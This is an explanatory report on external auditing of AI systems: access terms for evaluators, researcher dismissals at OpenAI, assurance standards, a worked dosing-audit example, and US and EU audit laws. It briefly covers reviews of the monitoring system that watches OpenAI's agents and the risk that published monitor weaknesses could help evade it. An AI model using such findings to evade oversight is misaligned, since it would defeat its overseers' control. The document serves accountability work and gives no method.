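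Neither Transluce nor METR takes pay from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. These two arrangements therefore give the auditor more financial independence than Accenture's does, but Anthropic promises broader access.

Transluce's published terms don't cover who may end the work early. But Transluce announced the pilot before it began, so readers will notice if no report appears. The hospital's auditor can protect herself the same way by publishing the claim, the sampling plan and the expected date of her report before she starts.

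### Stating the terms in the report

A reader can allow for restrictions only if the auditor discloses them. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, it disclosed at the start of its post that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. A right to approve a whole post gives a company more control than a right to remove secrets, because the company could refuse to approve a conclusion it disliked. The disclosure doesn't show that OpenAI changed anything in the post.

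Two other reviews at OpenAI show how much the terms can vary even when the same people are involved. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. OpenAI gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. The researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

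The other review examined the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents and ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose the redactions independently.

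That last condition is worse for readers than an ordinary redaction. If the summary of a dosing audit has a black bar where the rate should be, the manager knows to ask about it, but if the sentence has been deleted without a mark, she may assume the auditor never measured the rate. Transluce will be able to say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its own conclusions. METR and Redwood also expect more transparency in future reviews.

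The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard called AEF-1 on minimum operating conditions for such audits. Transluce plans to use it to document the terms of its pilot in its final report, which will also list the access Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions. If other assessors followed the same standard, a buyer could compare their terms without piecing them together from announcements and news reports. But disclosure doesn't make a restricted audit independent, because if the developer chose the sample, the buyer still has evidence only from that sample.

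### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded assessors also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni says he also worked on it.

The researchers and the company disagree about the reason for the dismissals. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing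 an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their contact with an outside group. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) prints in full a note in which OpenAI's research leaders deny that the company dismisses people for raising concerns. They also mention a serious breach of trust that the researchers' public letter left out, but don't say what it was. The company says it generally keeps such matters private.

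The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. Employers need to protect confidential information, and they often can't discuss a dismissal in detail. The researchers give specific accounts, but they have an obvious interest in how people see the case. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make later audits less informative. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. An employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong can't tell which conversations with an assessor are safe, and may avoid them all. The auditor would then hear fewer complaints and might conclude that there were fewer problems.

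In their letter, the researchers asked for well-defined internal procedures for working with outside experts. Apollo's list of approved employees is one such procedure, and it should at least reassure the people on it. But the employees with the most to report may not be on the list. A better rule would let any employee answer an assessor's questions about the agreed subject, define in writing the few things that must stay secret, and protect anyone who stays within those limits. In the dosing audit, for example, every pharmacist might be allowed to discuss any update with the auditor but not to reveal patients' names.

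### The developers' case for keeping control

AI companies have reasons for keeping some control besides the risk that secrets could reach rivals. Some findings could help attackers. For example, a detailed report on weaknesses in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to get past it.

A company's own staff also know its systems better than visitors do. An outsider with only a few days might mistake a planned test for an attack, or miss a fault because she doesn't know what the logs normally look like. She also needs someone to explain a training run before she can judge it, whereas engineers can measure a factory's soot without much help from the factory.

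Companies also present outside assessment as an addition to their own. OpenAI says independent tests supplement the evaluations it carries out under its own safety policy. Anthropic says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models and that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify. This division of work is sensible because a company has to test its models throughout development, while outside assessors may visit for only six weeks.

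Security is a good reason to screen assessors and make them use company devices, but letting a company veto team members is riskier, since it could use the veto to keep out its critics. Transluce's agreement describes OpenAI's screening as covering security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which gives Transluce some basis for objecting if OpenAI rejects someone for another reason. Transluce can take disputes over the agreement's terms to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee.

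In the hospital's case, the developer can reasonably remove patients' names before the auditor reads the log. It can do that without choosing which conversations she reads. Its pharmacists can explain why they think a grade is wrong, and the auditor can print their explanation, but she should make the final decision.

Technical measures could reduce the need for secrecy between developers and evaluators. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that evaluators, like developers, need privacy, for instance to protect their test questions. It explores cryptographic and hardware methods of protecting both sides' secrets. A secure computer might, for example, run the evaluator's questions on the developer's model without showing either party the other's files. This would help with tests, but an auditor would still have to read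 documents and talk to people.

Outside assessment only complements a company's own work, but that is also no reason to restrict it heavily. An assessor who sees only the tests, staff and records the company selected may miss the same faults the company missed. She adds most when she can look where the company didn't expect her to and publish what she finds.

### Who should pay

Anthropic says it is funding Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, but that pooled or government sources should fund it in the long term. Gujarat's central fund is the closest tested example of such funding. Factories under the new rules couldn't withhold an auditor's fee, and auditors couldn't increase it by writing a more favourable report.

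Companies sometimes create an outside inspector together before the law requires it. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of a steam boiler that exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, part of a system that now inspects products from cars to medical devices.

Pooled funding can still leave the auditor dependent on the companies she audits. If five AI companies contribute equally and can leave at any time, any one of them can cut the auditor's budget by 20%. If they also appoint the pool's managers, they may choose people who favour lenient auditors. Contributions therefore need to be compulsory or fixed for several years, and somebody other than the contributors should assign the auditors. Government funding would free the auditor from the companies' control, but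 she would then depend on officials who may want a national company to succeed.

Buyers could also pay for the audit. If the dosing audit cost $500,000, fifty hospitals considering the same assistant could pay $10,000 each. They could choose the auditor together, set the scope and require the developer to give her the complete log as a condition of sale. Hospitals that had already installed the assistant might hope for a good result, so they should still have a second team regrade a random share of the conversations.

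## Signing the opinion, and what the law requires

The auditor estimates that 1.3% of the assistant's conversations about medicines contained unsafe dosing advice. She could email this estimate to the purchasing manager or sign it as an audit opinion. Signing would change what can happen to her if the estimate is wrong, but it wouldn't make the estimate more accurate.

### What a signature adds

A signed opinion names the person or firm responsible for it and states the criteria they applied, in this case the rubric and the dose limits in the hospital's drug reference. The signature may also create a duty of care, a legal obligation to work as carefully as a competent member of the profession would. If the auditor falls short and her client loses money as a result, the client can sue her for negligence. If she belongs to a professional body, it may fine or expel her.

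The hospital may not be her client, though, and courts have been reluctant to let everyone who reads a report sue its author. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), an accounting firm certified the accounts of a rubber importer that was insolvent. The firm supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that the importer would show them to other people. A lender relied on one and lost its money. New York's highest court decided that the lender, which had no contract with the accountants, could sue them for fraud but not for negligence.

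Many American states now follow a more generous rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that judges often consult. Under this rule, an accountant owes a duty to a limited group of people if she knows that they will receive her report and rely on it for a particular kind of decision. Courts have had few chances to apply either rule to AI audits, so the manager should make sure that the report names the hospital as an intended user and states that the hospital will use it to decide whether to buy the assistant. She should also check whether the contract caps the auditor's liability, because a cap equal to the audit fee might cover little of the harm.

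The threat of a lawsuit encourages careful work but doesn't guarantee it. Arthur Andersen faced that threat and still signed off on Enron's misstated accounts.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two auditors can sign opinions on the same claim after doing very different amounts of work. Accountants have a standard for this, ISAE 3000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board publishes. It covers assurance on subjects other than past financial results, such as a company's carbon emissions, and an auditor could apply it to a claim about an AI system. It defines two levels:

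- **Reasonable assurance.** The auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of approving a materially false claim acceptably low. She states her conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the claim is fairly stated."
- **Limited assurance.** The auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk, though the result must still mean something to its users. She states her conclusion negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the claim is materially misstated."

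Neither level corresponds to a fixed percentage, so 95% confidence in a sample is not the same as reasonable assurance. The auditor also has to consider whether the log is complete, whether the graders are competent and whether anyone has altered the records. These levels differ from Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels, the lowest of which is also called "limited".

The negative wording can sound more reassuring than it should. Suppose another auditor interviewed the developer's staff, read its test summaries and read 50 conversations chosen at random. If 1.3% of all conversations are unsafe, there is about a 52% chance that none of the 50 is unsafe (0.987⁵⁰). He could then truthfully write that nothing had come to his attention, even though the developer's claim was false. A manager who sees that phrase should check how many conversations the auditor read.

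### Four possible opinions

An auditor can reach one of four conclusions. ISAE 3000 calls the favourable one "unmodified", but "unqualified" is the more familiar name.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | How it could arise for the dosing claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Unqualified** | The claim is right in all material respects | The whole confidence interval is below 1%, and the log is complete |
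| **Qualified** | The claim is right except for a specific matter that is important but limited | The same result, except that one small clinic's conversations are missing |
| **Adverse** | The claim is materially wrong, and the error affects it as a whole | The whole confidence interval is above 1% |
| **Disclaimer** | The auditor couldn't get enough evidence, and the gap could affect the whole claim | The developer refuses to hand over the complete log |

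An error is material if it could reasonably change the decisions of the people who use the report. In 20,000 conversations, a rate of 1% would mean 200 unsafe ones, and the auditor estimates that there were 263, or 1.3%. The developer might argue that this difference is too small to matter, but a hospital that planned for fewer than 200 unsafe conversations would probably want to know about it.

The developer might ask instead for a qualified opinion, one saying that the claim holds "except for" some difficult conversations. That would be misleading, because the claim was a single figure for all conversations about medicines. If that figure is wrong, the auditor has no other part of the claim to approve.

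A disclaimer means that the auditor doesn't know whether the claim is true, so it is not a milder kind of adverse opinion. If she had only the LLM judge's grades, with their corrected range of 0 to 2.4%, and no way to have people read more conversations, she would have to disclaim. The manager would have no audit evidence for or against the claim.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The developer may also offer a certificate of compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its work. To earn the certificate, the developer must show an outside certification body that it assesses the risks of its AI systems, assigns people to manage them, checks its own procedures and corrects the problems it finds.

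The certificate doesn't show how often the assistant gives unsafe advice. The standard sets no maximum rate for dosing errors, and a developer could meet all its requirements while 1.3% of conversations were unsafe. The certification body might ask to see how the developer investigates patients' complaints, for example, without reading enough conversations to estimate how many are unsafe.

This evidence still helps the manager judge whether the developer will find and fix its assistant's mistakes next year, which is more likely if it has a working process for investigating complaints. The manager should check which products and offices the certificate covers, because a company can certify only part of its business. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter inspection each year, and the developer may replace the model several times in that time.

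### The opinion on the dosing claim

After the pharmacists' readings, the auditor can write:

> "**Adverse opinion.** The developer claims that fewer than 1% of conversations about medicines contained unsafe dosing advice. In our opinion, this claim is materially wrong. We estimate the rate at 1.3% (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 1.9%). The evidence supports a claim of 'under 2%' for the logs we examined and the version of the assistant that produced them. We express no opinion on any other version, setting or period."

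She can fairly offer "under 2%" after the test because the confidence interval rules out every rate above 1.9% at once. Any higher limit follows from the same test, so choosing one doesn't give the developer another chance to pass. Changing the definition of "unsafe" at this stage would be cheating.

The rest of the report has to let a reader see what the opinion depends on:

- **Version.** The model, standing instructions, settings, drug database and filters, with hashes where the developer keeps them.
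- **Period.** The first and last dates of the conversations in the log.
- **Sample.** All 600 conversations that the LLM judge flagged and a random 1,000 of the 19,400 it passed. The auditor also looked for 3,000 sessions from the clinics' own records and found all of them in the developer's log.
- **Access refused.** Suppose the developer refused to let her search the model's training data. She couldn't check whether the benchmark's prompts had leaked into it, so she didn't rely on the benchmark score.
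- **Methods.** How the pharmacists graded the conversations and settled disputes, with the rubric attached.
- **Error rates.** The pharmacists' kappa was 0.88. Suppose each of them initially missed nine of the 208 conversations finally found to be unsafe, or about 4%.
- **Events that end its validity.** These include any change to the version described above.

The LLM judge's error rates can go in an appendix, because the pharmacists' sample already accounts for the unsafe conversations the judge missed. According to the final estimates, it caught 205 of 263 (78%).

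The pharmacists' mistakes matter more. If their misses were independent, both would have missed fewer than one of the unsafe conversations they read. But if one pharmacist doesn't know about a rare drug interaction, the other may not either. The upper end of the interval is 375 unsafe conversations, and 2% of 20,000 is 400, so "under 2%" would still hold if both pharmacists had missed up to about 6% of the unsafe conversations. If they missed many more than that, she would have to withdraw it. The adverse opinion on "under 1%" would stand, because extra unsafe conversations would put the rate further above 1%.

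In an adverse opinion, the auditor states that the developer's figure is wrong and gives the manager a better one. She can compare that figure with the alternatives, and the hospital may still decide to buy the assistant.

### Why an update can void the opinion

The opinion on the logged conversations still holds after the model is replaced, because it covers what the assistant told patients last spring. But it is a guide to next year's conversations only while the assistant and its patients stay much the same.

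A small update could make the figure useless. Suppose 5% of conversations concern children, and a new version of the assistant no longer asks how old the patient is. If half of those conversations then contain unsafe advice, the overall rate could rise from 1.3% to as much as 3.8%. This could happen even if the assistant's answers about adults stayed the same and the developer described the update as an improvement in speed.

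Changes outside the model can have the same effect. The hospital might start offering the assistant on its children's ward, or its drug reference might lower the maximum dose of a common painkiller, which would make some previously safe answers unsafe. The opinion should therefore list these events too, and give an expiry date that applies even if none of them occurs.

The manager won't know about an update unless somebody tells her, so the purchase contract should require the developer to give notice. She could then ask for the new version to be tested with the 1,000 benchmark prompts and the LLM judge before patients use it. A sharp rise in unsafe answers would be a reason to delay the update. A result similar to the old version's wouldn't renew the opinion, but it could justify using the new version for a few weeks while the auditor collects fresh conversations.

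### What the law requires

None of the AI laws and agreements described below would require the developer to commission this audit. They mostly concern companies that train the most capable models, and risks far more severe than a wrong dose. A state can still pursue a developer whose advertised error rate it considers misleading, as Texas did with Pieces Technologies, but this doesn't oblige developers to commission an audit beforehand.

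The terms in the table come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the California texts reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The wording of the White House accord is in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

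| Measure | Status | Who may audit | What they examine | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Yearly audits compulsory from 1 January 2028 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer, or the developer in it | Whether the developer complied with the act's safety and disclosure duties | The state and the public, with redactions |
| **California AB 1405** | Binding on auditors from 1 January 2029 | Auditors on a state register | Controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law | The audited company |
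| **California SB 813** | Voluntary, with state criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Organisations that the state has designated | The risks of an AI system or model | Whoever the parties choose. The state receives a yearly report on the organisation's methods |
| **EU code of practice** | Voluntary, as a way to meet binding duties | Qualified independent evaluators | A model's most serious risks | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
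| **White House accord** | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | Whether a company's controls and monitoring work as intended | A committee of the company's board |

The table omits New York's RAISE Act because the act requires no independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and applies to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Advocates had wanted compulsory audits in New York's law and in California's earlier law on frontier models, but neither final law includes them (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

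#### Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require such audits when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

Each of these developers must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so even a thousand separate dosing errors wouldn't qualify. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

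The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor then signs to certify the results. The act doesn't require the auditor to test whether the model is dangerous. The developer writes its own framework and sets the thresholds for when a model might pose a catastrophic risk, so a company could receive a clean report by following a lenient framework, provided it covered all the topics the act lists.

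A statement that a company "passed its Illinois audit" is evidence about the company's conduct, as is a record showing that a pharmacist approved every update.

The act gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for her work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Within 30 days of receiving her report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. A developer that skips the audit, makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance or fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can bring a case over these violations.

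These penalties apply to the developer. The act sets none for an auditor who signs a careless report, so a hospital or an injured person would have to rely on the ordinary law of negligence or fraud, which the act leaves in place.

#### California's two laws

Under AB 1405, from 2029 auditors must register with the state before they sell or carry out an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with California law. A registered auditor may not audit her own work, negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or assign anyone to the audit who had a major role in its subject in the previous 12 months. She must keep her evidence for at least ten years. If she breaks the rules, the state can remove her from the register and refer her to the attorney general.

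The law also requires the report to describe the audit's scope and results, anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in her evidence or access. She must then sign and date a statement that she followed the law's requirements. The dosing opinion needs much the same disclosures, although the dosing audit would probably fall outside the law if its only purpose were to check a sales claim. Licensed accountants can meet the reporting and independence requirements by following their profession's existing standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

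SB 813 creates a class of "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. The law expressly does not require any developer to use such an organisation, but it does offer a modest incentive to do so. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

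Suppose a child in California falls ill after following the assistant's advice. The developer could tell the court that it had commissioned such an audit, but this wouldn't give it immunity. The family's lawyers would presumably ask what the audit found, and an adverse opinion that the developer had ignored might help their case more than the developer's.

#### The EU code and the White House accord

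The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Companies can follow the code of practice to show that they comply.

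Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test these models, alongside their own tests. A company can go without outside evaluators only if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the added uncertainty in its risk assessment. The company sends the results to the AI Office, which supervises these models, and publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

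The code therefore calls for outsiders to examine what a model can do, while Illinois calls for them to check whether a company followed the rules. A company could advertise either check as an "independent safety audit".

The White House accord is less specific than both. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and send the reports to a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord provides no common testing method or government-appointed auditor. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards, and the accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

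#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it with Democratic support on 23 July 2026. Its requirements would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes a bill under which an independent organisation would have to decide whether a company's safety measures were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. This is harder to judge than whether the company followed its own framework, and the answer is more useful to the public. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

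The government would license these organisations and could revoke a licence if their work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this model. To judge reliability, officials would presumably need to see the verifiers' findings as well as their methods. Fathom still wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

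Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could become part of a larger package ready for a vote in December. The office of Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-sponsor, said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If Congress passed it in that form, federal rules could replace the Illinois audit before the first one took place.

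### How a compulsory audit worked in New York City

Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois act, but New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers that use these tools must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

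These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use automated tools. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, because the city's rules apply only where a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrides other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters also read each CV could decide that the score was only one factor among several and publish nothing. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is exempt or breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

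The same freedom may have made the published results look better. Nearly all the reports gave impact ratios above 0.8, and a common rule of thumb treats lower ratios as a sign of possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a poor ratio also had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply, because publishing the figure could help a rejected applicant sue. The missing reports could therefore be the worst ones, as could the conversations that a developer chooses not to hand over.

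Enforcement did little to discourage this. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller's office, found that the city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. That isn't surprising, since an applicant who gets no notice may never learn that software rejected her. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls didn't reach the right department.

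The city had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The fines start at no more than $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations. Each day counts separately, so the fines could add up, but only if somebody detects the violation.

Illinois has avoided some of these problems. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue leave a developer less room to decide that it is exempt than a rule based on how much weight a recruiter gives a score. From 2027, large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Once audits begin, anyone can compare the list with the companies' websites and see whose audit report is missing. A developer could still avoid both the list and the audit by understating the computing power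 it used, which outsiders can't easily measure.

A bad result also has clearer consequences in Illinois, where a developer that violated its own framework could owe $1 million. New York City's Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very poor impact ratio without breaking that law. But the city's ratios can be compared across employers. Illinois's phrase "substantially complied" doesn't allow such comparisons, because two auditors might treat the same late risk assessment differently, one as a material deviation and the other as a minor lapse.

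The White House accord has the same weakness as Local Law 144. Its four commitments send the outside auditor's findings to a board committee but don't require the company to publish them. If a company that signed it publishes nothing, the public can't tell whether the auditor found no problems, found serious ones or was never hired.
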